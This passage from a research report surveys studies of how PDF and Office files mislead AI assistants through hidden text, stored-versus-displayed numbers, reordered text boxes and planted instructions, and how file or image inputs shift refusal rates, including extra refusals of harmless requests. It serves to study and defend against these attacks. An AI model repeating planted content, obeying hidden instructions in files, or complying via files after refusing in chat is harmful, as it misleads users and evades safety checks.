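A wrong extraction only harms the employee if it reaches the answer. Liu and Ming compare the claims a person can see in the document with those in the extracted text. The extracted claims must not add or contradict anything important, or omit anything that would change the result of the task. The same conditions apply to the model's answer, so an accurate summary of false text still fails.

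For this part of the study, the researchers put the mechanisms into realistic one-page documents. Some contained short news articles, which the model had to summarize in two or three sentences. One showed a story about a library reopening after repairs, while the stored text made an allegation about the renovation. Other documents contained a fact, and the model had to answer a question about it using only the document. Eleven mechanisms appeared in both kinds of test. In total, there were 36 combinations of mechanism and task. None of the false texts contained instructions for the model.

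The researchers viewed every document in ten PDF programs to make sure the false claim was not visible in any of them. They then sent each document to seven services through the companies' APIs, making ten separate calls per case. The tests used the models available in March 2026.

| Model | Developer | Mechanisms that produced a false answer at least once, out of 25 |
|---|---|---:|
| GPT-5.4 | OpenAI | 21 |
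| Grok 4.2 | xAI | 17 |
| Kimi K2.6 | Moonshot | 17 |
| Qwen-Long | Alibaba | 17 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | Anthropic | 15 |
| GLM-5.1 | Zhipu | 14 |
| Gemini 3 | Google | 12 |

Across the seven services, 113 of the 175 service-mechanism pairs (about 65%) produced a false answer. The researchers read every successful summary themselves. They counted a response only if the model presented the false claim as part of the document, not if it merely warned the user about hidden text.

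To check that the models weren't inventing the claims, the researchers removed the mechanisms from the PDFs and kept the visible pages and the requests the same. Each service processed each of the 36 combinations five times, and none of the 1,260 control runs produced the false claim or answer. This is strong evidence that the false text in the PDFs caused the errors.

The totals count a case as successful if even one of its ten calls gives a false answer. This generous definition makes little difference in practice, because 65 of the 69 successful summary cases and 96 of the 100 successful question cases gave the false claim in at least eight calls. Ten calls are too few to measure a rate precisely. Even if all ten give the false claim, the true rate could be as low as 72%, according to the confidence interval that Liu and Ming report.

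The services also failed in different ways. GPT-5.4 repeated false claims from all eleven hidden-text mechanisms and all three false declarations, but from only one of the three reading-order files, while Qwen-Long failed on all three reading-order files. Kimi K2.6 resisted four of the hidden-text mechanisms but none of the false declarations. Liu and Ming attribute these patterns mainly to the software that prepares the PDF for the model, not to the model's abilities, and they found that totals differed between some companies' web chats and cloud versions.

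The table is therefore a poor ranking of the models. It is also a poor guide to the risk from an average PDF, because the researchers built the mechanisms themselves and selected the ones that worked. The results don't mean that 12 to 21 of every 25 ordinary quotations would deceive the assistant. The 25 mechanisms are not a complete list, so a service that resisted all of them could still fail on another.

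Every main test document was one page long. In a long report, the software might split the false passage between two chunks, or a search might never select it. To test whether the mechanisms depended on specially built files, the researchers inserted 14 of the mechanisms into an existing PDF without changing the look of its first page. For each mechanism, at least one of the six text-only programs recovered the false text. This suggests that an attacker could adapt a genuine document, but it does not show how the seven services would handle a long one.

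Liu and Ming reported the problem to all seven companies before submitting the paper. Any of them may have changed its PDF software since March, so the totals may not apply to current versions.

OpenAI, Anthropic and Google all say that their APIs give the model both extracted text and page images, which show what the employee sees. If this was already the case in March, GPT-5.4, Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3 received the correct version and still repeated the false one for 12 to 21 mechanisms. Adding the image is apparently not enough to protect the model when it also receives the wrong text and nobody tells it which to trust.

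Using the image alone would avoid this conflict, but it can introduce other errors. In the inquiry report that the DAISY Consortium tested, the AI service Mistral OCR changed the place name Portapique to "Portuguese" in each of five runs. Google's Gemini Flash 3.5 was much more accurate, making only four confirmed changes in about 70,000 words. Three silently altered spelling or grammar, and the fourth changed the surname "Mae" to "Mac".

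## Can spreadsheets, Word files and slides mislead the model too?

They can, partly because many extractors ignore some of the display rules stored in Word, Excel and PowerPoint files, such as an instruction to show a number in thousands. The Office application applies those rules when someone opens the file. If the supplier sends the quotation as a spreadsheet, the employee and the assistant may therefore get different totals from the same cell. This problem does not apply to PDFs.

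Two studies from 2026 measured the problem. In August, Liu and Ming, who ran the PDF study, and three other researchers reported on Office files in *Beyond the Editing Canvas* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026). They searched the format's specification for features that could make the displayed view differ from the extracted view, then tried those features on commercial services. In November, Li reported tests of ten extractors and eight AI products.

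### A package of linked parts

Microsoft Office has used Office Open XML (OOXML) as its default format since Office 2007. A .docx, .xlsx or .pptx file is a ZIP archive of smaller files called parts. Most parts are XML, a text format that labels each piece of data. Relationship files inside the archive link the parts, for example by recording which footer belongs to a document.

A Word file stores its main text in one part and its headers, footers, footnotes, comments and styles in others. An Excel file has a part for each worksheet and a separate one for formatting, so a number can be stored apart from the rule for displaying it. A PowerPoint file has a part for each slide and stores speaker notes separately. Text can also appear in an image's description, a shape's name or the document's properties.

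According to Li, an extractor has to make three choices to turn this package into text. It chooses which parts to read and what in them counts as visible. It chooses whether to apply display rules, such as number formats, or output the stored values. It also chooses how to order the text in one sequence, even when the file arranges it in two dimensions, as on a slide. The specification defines how Word marks hidden text and how number formats work, but it gives no reading order for the text boxes on a slide.

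### Two numbers for one cell

Li's main example is a budget spreadsheet with its total in cell B9. The cell stores 1,000,000, and its style refers to a number format in another part of the file. The format ends with a comma, which makes Excel divide the number by 1,000 before displaying it. Excel shows $1,000, but an extractor that ignores the format outputs 1,000,000.

Six of the seven spreadsheet extractors that Li tested made this mistake. The exception, an open-source program called Apache Tika, applied the format and output $1,000. But when Liu and colleagues used a number format that displays one fixed value whatever the cell contains, all eight spreadsheet tools they tested, including Tika, output the stored number.

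The other example involves a formula. An Excel cell can store both a formula and its last calculated result, so that a program can show the result without recalculating it. In a file that Liu and colleagues describe, the formula gives 57,299, but an attacker has replaced the stored result with 92,874. Excel recalculates the formula when it opens the file and displays 57,299. An extractor that cannot calculate formulas outputs 92,874. All eight tools output the planted number in this kind of test, including LibreOffice, an office suite that can calculate formulas.

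It is common to read a formula's stored result instead of the formula itself. *FinSheet-Bench* (2026), a test of how well language models answer questions about financial spreadsheets, converts its workbooks this way, using a Python library. This works well if Excel calculated and saved the file, but other programs can create a workbook without calculating anything. XlsxWriter, a library that writes Excel files, stores 0 as the result of each formula and sets a flag for the spreadsheet application to recalculate everything on opening, according to its documentation page *Working with Formulas*.

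rust_xlsxwriter's *Formula Results*, the documentation for a sister library, warns that software without a formula engine will show only the zeros. It names Excel viewers, PDF converters and some mobile apps. If the supplier's ordering system produces quotations in this way, the employee sees the correct total and the assistant may receive 0, although nobody has tried to deceive her. She would probably notice a total of zero. She would be less likely to notice a zero that the model had included in a larger calculation.

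The number on the screen can also be wrong. McDaid (2023) explains in *Stale Value Formatting* that cells can show out-of-date values in Excel's manual mode, which suspends calculation. Excel also opens some files from the internet in Protected View, which blocks editing. In a post on a software vendor's forum, *formulas in excel spreadsheet do not calculate until enable editing is clicked*, Karagic reported that formula cells in Excel 2010 showed 0 until someone enabled editing. This is one user's report about an old version. If current versions behave the same way, an employee who only previews an emailed quotation could see the planted 92,874 herself, and the assistant's answer would match it.

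### A missing limit, a hidden prefix and a reversed clause

An extractor can also mislead the model by leaving out text that readers can see on the page. Li made a pump manual whose footer gives the maximum safe pressure as 80 psi (pounds per square inch). Word stores the footer outside the main text, so an extractor that reads only the main text drops it. A summary of the manual may then omit the pressure limit even if every sentence in it is accurate, and the employee can't detect the omission by looking for false statements.

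A hidden prefix can reverse the meaning of a word. Word divides a paragraph into runs, stretches of text with the same formatting, and editing often splits a word between two runs. Extractors therefore join neighbouring runs without adding a space. In Li's audit report, the page shows "authorized", but a hidden run just before it contains "un". An extractor that includes hidden runs outputs "unauthorized", and a filter that inspected this text would find an ordinary dictionary word. All six Word extractors in Li's study join runs, and all nine Word tools that Liu and colleagues tested output text marked as hidden.

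Slides can mislead the model without any hidden text. Li placed three text boxes in a row so that a slide read "Contractor indemnifies Client", meaning that the contractor must cover the client's losses. The file lists the boxes from right to left. An extractor that follows this order outputs "Client indemnifies Contractor", which makes the client cover the contractor's losses.

Sorting the boxes by position can fail too, because Li also placed each box slightly higher than the one to its left. The difference is far smaller than a pixel, so a reader sees a straight line, but a program that sorts strictly from top to bottom starts with the box on the right and reverses the clause. In a separate test with four boxes in two rows, five PowerPoint extractors produced three different orders. Only Docling, an open-source document converter, put the boxes in the order a person would read them.

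### What the extractors expose and drop

Li wanted to know how many places in an Office file could cause such differences, and calls each place that can contain text a channel. To find them, Li analysed the source code of several libraries for the XML elements they could read. This was harder than an ordinary code search because some libraries declare the elements' names in one place and use them indirectly elsewhere. For python-pptx, a common PowerPoint library, a generic analysis found 2 elements, while Li's method found 179.

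The code shows what a library can read, but not what it outputs. Li put a unique marker in each channel, ran the ten extractors on the files, and searched their output for the markers. In 31 channels, at least one extractor's output differed from the displayed view. In 19 of these, an extractor included text that a reader would not see, and in the other 12, an extractor dropped text that a reader would see.

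The problems varied by format. PowerPoint had ten channels with unseen text and one with dropped text, Word had four and eight, and Excel had five and three.

Tools that read more of a file omit less visible text but also output more unseen text. Across the three formats, Tika dropped text from only one visible channel but output text from 15 invisible ones. The Word library python-docx output text from one invisible channel and dropped text from six visible ones, including headers, footers and footnotes. Liu and colleagues tested only for unseen text. In their results, python-docx tied with two other tools as the safest for Word files because it output the planted text for only one of eight Word mechanisms. A developer who chose it for that reason would lose the pump's pressure limit.

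### Five attacks on eight products

In October 2026, Li tested five attacks on four chat assistants (ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Microsoft 365 Copilot) and four coding agents, which can run tools on a file themselves (OpenAI's Codex, Anthropic's Claude Code, Google's Antigravity and GitHub's Copilot CLI). Four were the number format, the omitted footer, the hidden prefix and the reversed clause. The fifth was an operations report with a hidden claim that the company had passed a security audit. None of the files contained instructions for the model.

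Li ran each attack ten times on each product, for a total of 400 trials. Li asked the chat assistants to summarise the file and gave the coding agents a question or task suited to each document. An attack counted as a success if the answer gave the attacker's version without mentioning a discrepancy. This happened in 64% of trials.

| Attack | Successes against chat assistants (out of 40) | Successes against coding agents (out of 40) | Overall success rate |
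|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Number format | 40 | 30 | 88% |
| Hidden claim | 30 | 22 | 65% |
| Hidden prefix | 29 | 20 | 61% |
| Omitted footer | 16 | 30 | 58% |
| Reversed clause | 35 | 5 | 50% |

The number format misled every chat assistant in every trial, even though it involves no hidden text. The reversed clause usually didn't mislead the coding agents, which can unpack a slide and inspect the coordinates of its boxes. Every product was misled in all ten trials of at least one attack, and products from the same company could have very different overall failure rates.

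The percentages are less precise than 400 trials might suggest, because Li used only a few documents for each attack. Ten successes with the same file show that a product handles that file consistently, but not that it would make the same mistake with other files. The footer results for chat assistants are also hard to interpret, because a summary might leave out a pressure limit for brevity even if the model received it. The coding agents, by contrast, were asked for the operating limits.

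Li ran a further experiment that removed the doubt about summaries, though it still used few documents. It bypassed the products' file-handling software and gave GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 only extracted text and a direct question, such as what the pump's maximum safe operating pressure was. Li used markitdown, Microsoft's open-source converter, to extract the text from either the misleading file or a clean file that stored the same visible content in a form the converter could read correctly. Li left out the reversed clause because its order depends on the extractor.

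All three models gave the attacker's version in all ten trials of each remaining attack, for a total of 120 wrong answers. With text from the clean files, they correctly gave the reader's version all 120 times. Li kept the model and question the same in each comparison, so the extracted text must have caused the errors.

The models also had little chance of noticing the problem. None of them questioned a total a thousand times larger than the one displayed in the spreadsheet. Claude Opus 5.5 checked the total against the individual items, but the items added up to it because the converter had ignored the number format on those cells too.

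### From 639 candidates to 21 mechanisms

Liu and colleagues first divided the specification into 23 chunks and had Claude Opus 4.8 look for features that could make Office and an extractor show different content. After merging duplicates, they had 639 candidates.

A language model then wrote a program to build a small test file for each candidate. Each file was meant to contain one marker that Office would display and one that it would not. This worked for 542 candidates. The researchers opened the files in Microsoft Office and had another model check screenshots for the markers, which left 412. They ran these files through 13 extraction tools, and for 163 of them at least one tool output the marker that Office did not show. Of these, 104 were duplicates and 38 fell outside the study's scope, leaving 21 mechanisms.

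Twelve of the mechanisms affect Excel, eight affect Word and one affects PowerPoint. Besides the formula and number-format examples, they include hidden worksheets, rows hidden by a filter, values underneath merged cells, and text boxes beyond the edge of a Word page. Fourteen worked on at least two-thirds of the tools that support the format, and the other seven worked on a third or less. All fourteen put the planted content where the file keeps its ordinary text or numbers, while the other seven used places that many extractors skip, such as a table's description.

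The researchers then built ten realistic documents for each mechanism, using excerpts from financial reports. In some of the 210 documents, the planted fact replaced a figure the model had to look up. In others, it was an invented disclosure, such as a liability that does not appear in the visible report. They sent every document ten times to the APIs of four models: GPT-5.5, Kimi K2.6, Qwen-doc-turbo and GLM 5.2.

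Across 8,400 trials, the APIs returned the planted fact in between 48% (GLM) and 76% (Kimi) of cases. Two language models judged every answer and always agreed, and the researchers reached the same verdicts in the 420 cases they checked by hand. They also tested each document once in seven web chatbots, where the rates ranged from 52% to 76%. Only one mechanism, a worksheet header, failed against every API and chatbot.

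As a control, the researchers removed the mechanism from each document and sent the clean version to each API once. None of the 840 answers contained the planted fact. With the mechanism in place, 98.3% of the combinations of document and API led to the same verdict in all ten trials. The verdicts would vary more if the models were making random reading errors, so a fixed conversion step before the model is a better explanation.

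### What counts as the displayed view?

Li's 64% and the August study's 48% to 76% aren't directly comparable because they are averages over different sets of attacks. Li gave equal weight to five attacks, while Liu and colleagues gave equal weight to 21 mechanisms, more than half of them for Excel. Neither figure estimates how often a file from a real supplier would mislead the assistant.

Liu and colleagues provide stronger evidence about planted facts because they used many more documents and ran clean versions through the same APIs. Li also tested dropped text and changes in reading order, which the August study left out, and included coding agents.

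Both studies compare the extracted text with what Microsoft Office shows by default, but they define the default view differently. Li uses what a reader sees on a Word page laid out for printing, in an ordinary Excel worksheet or during a PowerPoint slide show. Liu and colleagues use the window in which a person normally edits the file. Li therefore counts speaker notes as unseen text because they do not appear in a slide show, while Liu and colleagues exclude them because PowerPoint has a dedicated area for notes. PowerPoint's editing window also shows hidden slides and text beside the slide. The different definitions probably explain much of why Li found ten PowerPoint channels with unseen text and Liu and colleagues found a single PowerPoint mechanism.

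The studies also disagree about white text on a white page. Li counts it as invisible because a reader cannot make it out, but Liu and colleagues do not, because Office still draws it. The two studies also disagree about worksheet headers, which Excel prints but does not show in its normal view. Li lists them as visible text that extractors should output but some drop, while Liu and colleagues treat them as unseen text that an extractor should not present as part of the sheet.

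For numbers, the stored value is sometimes a better answer than the displayed one. People often honestly format a cell so that 1,000,000 displays as 1,000, under a heading such as "thousands of dollars". A reader who sees the heading understands the figure as one million, but a model that received only the displayed number would give an answer too small by a factor of 1,000. Li counts 1,000,000 as the wrong answer, which is reasonable only if nothing on the sheet says the figures are in thousands.

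Microsoft's *Display dates, times, currency, fractions, or percentages* explains that a number format changes only how a number looks. Excel calculates with the actual value and shows it in the formula bar. If the employee wants to add the supplier's total to her department's budget, she needs the actual value, including any cents that the display rounds away. Li's proposed defence, Prism, gives the model only the displayed version, so it would leave out those cents. But if she wants to know what her manager approved after looking at the sheet, the displayed value matters more. She also needs the number format for dates, because Excel stores a date as a number.

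A stored formula result can also be useful as a record of what the author saw when saving the file, since Excel may calculate a new result every day if the formula depends on today's date. The planted 92,874 isn't such a record, because the formula never produced it. An extractor can't tell an old result from a planted one without recalculating the formula, and even then a genuine stored result may not match the new one.

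When a cell's displayed and stored values differ, the most useful answer gives both and explains the difference. Antigravity did this in one of Li's tests, reporting that a cell displayed 1,000 but stored 1,000,000.

### How common are these features in ordinary files?

Li searched 2,229 Office files from national open-data portals and a research collection of government documents. Li ignored empty placeholders and counted a number format only if it substantially changed the displayed value.

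| Format | Feature | Share of files |
|---|---|---:|
| PowerPoint | Speaker notes | 71% |
| PowerPoint | Text outside the slide | 5% |
| PowerPoint | Hidden slide | 1% |
| Word | Footer | 56% |
| Word | Header | 24% |
| Word | Footnote | 13% |
| Word | Text box | 12% |
| Word | Hidden text | 7% |
| Excel | Value-changing number format | 7% |
| Excel | Hidden sheet | 6% |
| Excel | Cell comment | 5% |
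| Excel | Hidden row | 5% |

At these rates, an operator could not just reject every file with such a feature. A rule against speaker notes, for example, would block most of the presentations in Li's sample. But the rates do not measure how often an assistant would give a wrong answer. Dropping a footer that contains only a company name would rarely matter, and most of the value-changing formats only scale a number.

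Liu and colleagues found lower rates for some of the same features. They searched 4,263 files from public collections, and 17.5% contained at least one of their 21 mechanisms. Fewer than 2% of their spreadsheets had hidden worksheets, compared with 6% of Li's. Fewer than 2% of their Word files had hidden text, compared with 7% of Li's, although the two searches may not have counted exactly the same things. The files also came from different places, and government spreadsheets may contain more hidden sheets than others. Liu's 21 mechanisms don't include scaling formats, so the study has no figure to compare with the 7% for number formats.

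Files that aren't meant to deceive can also cause errors, especially when the answer is outside the main text. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (Shaik, Gomes and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, tested three web chat products in April and May 2026 with 902 questions about the structure and contents of 240 files. On questions about ordinary text in Word files, GPT-5.5 Thinking scored 100% and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 96%. On headers they scored 17% and 8%, and on footers 36% and 0%. Claude Opus 4.7 scored above 80% on footers.

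These results suggest that some products did not give the model the headers and footers. But the benchmark scores only the final answer, so it can't distinguish text the model never received from text it overlooked. Some of its categories are also very small. In Li's tests in October, ChatGPT resisted the footer attack in all ten trials. OpenAI may have improved its file handling since the spring, or the pump manual may have been an easier case.

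Gemini also scored 0% on questions about speaker notes. A product that leaves out the notes matches the displayed view by Li's definition, but it can't help an employee who opens a supplier's presentation, sees the delivery terms in the notes, and asks the assistant to explain them.

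## Does a safety test of the model cover the product that takes files?

Much of the published evidence about how language models behave comes from typed prompts sent through an API. The employee instead uses a chat product whose software converts the supplier's quotation before the model receives it. API test results apply to her product only if the added software makes little difference.

A model can score differently in a chat product than through the API even when no files are involved. Wang, Baumann and colleagues (2026), in *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces*, put the same typed questions to seven versions of ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through the API and through the chat websites. All seven scored lower on the websites, by an average of 3.4 percentage points across nine standard tests. Adding publicly circulated copies of the companies' system prompts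 to the API requests barely reduced the differences. Wang and colleagues could not confirm that each website ran exactly the same model as the API, so differences between the models may explain part of the gap.

With files, the gap can be much larger. The studies of PDFs and Office files both conclude that the ingestion path affects the errors more than the model does. Researchers can test this by changing either the path or the model while keeping the other the same.

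### One model, several paths

Liu and Ming ran their 25 PDF mechanisms through several products that use the same model. The table shows how many mechanisms produced a false answer at least once.

| Model | Developer's API | Developer's web chat | Another company's cloud |
|---|---:|---:|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 21 | 19 | 17 (Microsoft Azure) |
| Grok 4.2 | 17 | 18 | Not tested |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 15 | 19 | 15 (Amazon Bedrock) |
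| GLM-5.1 | 14 | 14 | Not tested |
| Gemini 3 | 12 | 0 | Not tested |

Kimi and Qwen also did better in web chat, with totals of 13 or 14 instead of 17, but the two Qwen tests used different models. Neither the API nor web chat is safer in general. A company that tested Claude only through the API would have missed at least four mechanisms that work in web chat.

The four mechanisms that failed on Azure placed text off the page, made it tiny, flattened it to zero height or changed the reading order. Azure's software probably removes or corrects some text with an unusual size or position, but it did not stop the false font tables or the replacement text.

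Running a model on one's own computer does not avoid the problem. Ollama and LM Studio, two applications for local models, passed the false text to the model for 16 and 17 of the 25 mechanisms, respectively. Liu and Ming checked the model's input in these tests, not its answers, so these totals aren't directly comparable with the table. The ActualText attacks failed on both applications, but only because their extractors ignore that property.

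None of the 25 misleading one-page PDFs fooled Gemini's web chat, probably because it read them as images. Liu and Ming then added harmless pages in front of the misleading one, and still none succeeded at 40 or 80 pages. At 120 pages, 21 of the 25 did, including all three false declarations and all eleven ways of hiding text. The user got no notice that the product had started to process the file differently.

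The change happened somewhere between 80 and 120 pages. The longer files were also larger and had more tokens, so the page count may not have triggered it. Cost is a likely reason for the switch. An auditor who used only short files would have missed the problem.

### Several models, one path

Changing the model while keeping the path had much less effect. Claude Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 differ widely in ability, but all three gave false answers for the same 15 PDF mechanisms. In the August study of Office files, Liu and colleagues tested Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 in the Claude app, and all three failed on the same 16 of 21 mechanisms.

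Similarly, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5 failed on the same Office mechanisms when Liu and colleagues ran 2,100 trials on each through the same API. But with PDFs, GPT-5.4 failed on 21 mechanisms and GPT-5.5 on 18. The three that no longer worked were off-page, tiny and flattened text, which had also not worked on Azure. A change to OpenAI's PDF software explains this better than GPT-5.5 being better at noticing false text, because that would probably have improved its results on Office files too.

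The Office study also compared APIs with web chats. GLM 5.2 failed on five more mechanisms in its web chat than through its API, although both were labeled as the same model. GPT-5.5 failed on 11 in its web chat and 14 through its API. Kimi K2.6 failed on the same 16 in both, so its two products may use the same extractor.

Three of GPT-5.5's 14 API failures were intermittent: the planted fact appeared in only four to six of every hundred trials. Liu and colleagues repeated these tests and asked the model to copy out the document's text. The planted fact appeared in a few of the copies, while the surrounding text stayed the same. This suggests that OpenAI's software does not always extract the same text from the same file.

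### When the model chooses how to read the file

The comparisons so far mostly involve products that convert a file in a fixed way. Coding agents can choose their own tools, and Li's tests of five Office attacks found large differences between products from the same company. Each percentage below is the share of 50 trials in which the product gave the attacker's version.

| Company | Chat assistant | Coding agent |
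|---|---|---|
| Google | Gemini, 100% | Antigravity, 22% |
| Anthropic | Claude, 80% | Claude Code, 24% |
| OpenAI | ChatGPT, 40% | Codex, 82% |
| Microsoft | Microsoft 365 Copilot, 80% | GitHub Copilot CLI, 86% |

Claude Code and Antigravity unpacked the Office files and inspected the parts inside. Codex and Copilot CLI relied on ordinary text extraction and did much worse. Antigravity did about as well as Claude Code with a smaller model, so careful inspection seems to matter more than model size.

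The comparison between chat assistants and agents doesn't isolate the effect of the path, because Li gave the two groups different tasks and two products from one company may run different models. These differences could explain part of the gap between 80% and 24%.

Notion offers a closer comparison because its users can switch models inside one application. Li imported the same five files and tested four models on them. Kimi K3 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro gave the attacker's version in every trial. GLM-5.3-max did so for four of the five attacks, and Grok-4.6-xhigh resisted all five.

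All four started with extracted text. Grok also had a vision model examine an image of the document as a person would see it. GLM did this only for the pump manual with the pressure limit in its footer, and that was the one attack it resisted.

This result shows that model behaviour matters, because changing the model in the same application reduced the attack's success rate from 100% to zero. But Grok avoided the errors by getting better input, and there is no sign that it could have detected them from the text alone. When Li gave three other models only the misleading text, all of them repeated the attacker's version every time.

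The claim that the path matters more than the model therefore holds best for products with a fixed conversion step. In an agent, the model chooses part of the path, so the effects of the path and the model are hard to separate. Notion may also give its models different tools or instructions, which would explain some of Grok's success. A better experiment would run all four models twice, once with the page image always included and once without it. If all four resisted the attacks with the image and failed without it, Grok's advantage would come from choosing to view the image.

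An agent may also choose differently from one run to the next. Copilot CLI reversed the contract clause in three of ten trials with the same slide, so a single successful test would be weak evidence that it is reliable.

### Working out which extractor a closed product uses

Companies rarely disclose which text extractor their chat product uses, but an outsider can often narrow down the possibilities. They upload a file that known extractors read differently, ask a question that reveals the extracted text, and compare the answer with each extractor's output.

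Liu and Ming tried this on two PDFs, using seven extractors available in LangChain, a framework for building applications on language models. The first PDF displays LARK-27, which is followed by the flattened, invisible characters XQ9. The second displays ABC in a font with misleading glyph names.

| Extractor | Text from the first PDF | Text from the second PDF |
|---|---|---|
| PyPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | The glyphs' names |
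| PyMuPDF | LARK-27XQ9 | CAB |
| PyPDFium2 | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| PDFMiner | LARK-27XQ9 | ABC |
| Unstructured | LARK-27X | ABC |
| Docling | XQ9LARK-27 | The glyphs' names |
| OpenDataLoader | LARK-27 | Nothing |

If an assistant reports the code as XQ9LARK-27, its extractor behaves like Docling. Liu and Ming say the two files distinguish all seven extractors, but the outputs they list for PyPDFium2 and PDFMiner are identical. A longer test with four mechanisms distinguished all 16 PDF programs in their main study.

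Among Office files, Word documents work best for identifying a product's extractor because Word extractors differ more than spreadsheet extractors do. Liu and colleagues compared 11 APIs and web chats with known extractors on eight Word mechanisms, and 8 of the 11 matched at least one extractor. Claude's web chat, DeepSeek's web chat and both Kimi products behaved like pandoc, an open-source document converter. Public information could confirm only Claude's match, because Anthropic has published instructions telling Claude to read Word files with pandoc.

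Knowing the name of the conversion software still leaves some uncertainty about what it extracts, because the result can depend on the version and output settings. Pandoc 3.8.3 missed a text box beyond the edge of the page, while version 3.10 included it. Pandoc also drops link addresses when it produces plain text but keeps them in Markdown, a simple format for marking up text.

A match shows that a product behaves like a known extractor on the test files, but it doesn't prove that the product uses that extractor. Other software may clean up the text or add OCR. In one test, Kimi's web chat displayed a record of using PyPDF2, a version of PyPDF, but its answer did not fit PyPDF2's output.

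An approximate match is still useful to an auditor. Li tested only a few documents per attack because the chat assistants had no automated way to upload files. An auditor who knows the likely extractor can run thousands of files through it on an ordinary computer, then upload only the most worrying ones to the real product. The auditor can also upload the same test files every month to detect unannounced changes in how a company handles files.

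Liu and colleagues examined 16 popular open-source AI projects and found that they rely on a small group of Office extractors, so a finding about one extractor may apply to many products. Four of the projects, including Microsoft's AutoGen, use markitdown. Attackers can also check which extractor a particular product uses to find out which mechanisms are likely to work on it.

### Do refusals hold when the request is in a file?

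The user can also be the attacker, putting a harmful request in a file and hoping the model will answer what it would refuse in the chat box. Even if the text is extracted accurately, the model may comply if its safety training works less well for some kinds of input than for others.

For images, the answer varies greatly between models. *MMAligner* (2026) reports that the average refusal rate of four open models fell by 31.61% when unsafe requests combined text and images. The rates for two of them, LLaVA and LLaVA-NeXT, fell below 5%.

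*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) found less change. Five of ten vision-language models refused more than 90% of directly harmful requests with or without an image. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's refusal rate fell from 90.7% to 76.9% when a harmful image accompanied the request. When the harmful text was in the image, the closest case to a scanned page, refusal rates ranged from 61% to 100%.

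Even a blank image can change how often a model refuses requests. Zhang, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models*, found a clear change in 17 of 22 model settings. Ten became stricter and seven became looser. The table gives refusal rates for some of these settings.

| Model | Harmful requests, text only | Harmful requests, blank image | Harmless requests, text only | Harmless requests, blank image |
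|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.9% | 92.5% | 4.5% | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 90.1% | 96.8% | 40.0% | 74.1% |
| MiMo-VL-7B, with reasoning | 90.7% | 71.0% | 22.9% | 3.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B-Clean | 61.8% | 29.3% | 20.9% | 4.8% |

The harmless requests matter because a stricter model may refuse ordinary work. If a product sends page images to a model like Qwen3-VL-2B, an honest user could get more refusals just because she attached a file. But Zhang and colleagues tested open models, most of them small, without the filters that surround a commercial assistant, so the rates can't predict how ChatGPT or Claude would respond. *Alignment Drift in Multimodal LLMs* (2026) included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, and the effect of leaving out the image also differed between models there.

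There is less evidence about harmful text in documents. *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks* (2026) tested nine leading models on a related problem, in which the user supplies harmful material and asks for something harmless, such as a translation. Harmful output was much easier to obtain when the model relied entirely on the user's material. This is close to uploading a dangerous document and asking for a summary.

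*Behavior Beyond Text* (2026) found that models sometimes refused a request in chat but carried it out when they could call a tool. In the worst cases, they carried out 66% of the requests they had refused in chat. An assistant that runs code on spreadsheets may therefore need separate tests of its chat replies and its tool use.

Tests with typed prompts can also miss instructions that someone else has planted in a file. In *Security Assessment of DeepSeek Harness with A.I.G* (2026), one method using hidden characters worked in about a quarter of trials with files but never with plain text. Page images can have the opposite effect. In *What Survives the Shift from Text to Pixels?* (2026), models followed far fewer instructions from page images than from text.

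In a commercial product, the model is not the only part that can stop a request. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) describes two others, a filter that checks the input and one that checks the finished answer. Anthropic's input filter stopped 18.6% of one set of 97 harmful requests sent to Claude Opus 5. If such a filter checked typed messages but not text in images, a user could avoid it by uploading a scan.

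### What the developers test

Developers publish many of their results in system cards, which describe a new model's abilities and risks. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5, from July 2026, covers both the Claude app and the API without a system prompt. Opus 5 handled harmful requests better in the app, where the system prompt contains safety instructions. Anthropic also tested malicious uses of coding agents and resistance to prompt injection.

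According to the card for Mythos 5, Anthropic found weaknesses in some areas of child safety and largely dealt with them by changing the Claude app's system prompt, while continuing to work on the model's training. A company that builds its own product on the API does not automatically get that prompt, so it would need its own protection.

Outside researchers have found large differences between how models respond through an API and in a product. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026), ChatGPT-4o referred users to help 40 times as often in the chat product as through the API. *Not the Same Protector* (2026) tested four models for a protective response called "safety confirmation". None of the thirty API responses included it, but every model gave it in at least one chat or voice product.

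OpenAI's safety overview reports that GPT-6 Astra responds more safely than GPT-5.6 Sol to difficult requests taken from real use and from attempts to break its safeguards. In an update with more detail on the limits of OpenAI's alignment tests, the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that "the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings".

At least one OpenAI card, for ChatGPT Images 2.5, describes a safeguard that examines uploaded material. OpenAI uses a separate model to check all text and images that go into the image generator, and blocks requests that break its rules. This check covers photographs that users upload to edit, but not PDFs they upload for a summary.

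These results cover differences in system prompts, tools and image generation, but they do not show whether Claude or ChatGPT would refuse the same request whether it came in a typed message, a Word file or a scanned PDF. Anthropic lists text and images as the inputs of Claude Sonnet 5.5, so a Word file must be converted to text or images before the model can use it. A test of the finished product would need to include that conversion, and Gemini's result at 120 pages suggests it should include long files as well as short ones.

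## When does the model obey text it finds in a file?

A model is most likely to obey text in a file when it resembles something the user would ask for. The newest models usually reject a planted command to steal data, but they may still carry out a small, harmless-looking request that the user never saw. For example, if a supplier's quotation contains a hidden instruction to recommend that supplier, the assistant may report the instruction, ignore it or follow it.

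Greshake, Abdelnabi and colleagues named this problem indirect prompt injection in 2023, in *Not What You've Signed Up For*. They pointed out that once an application feeds outside material to a model, a stranger can give the model instructions without access to the application. According to *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (2025), the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan then demonstrated publicly, in March 2023, that hidden text on a personal webpage could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information.

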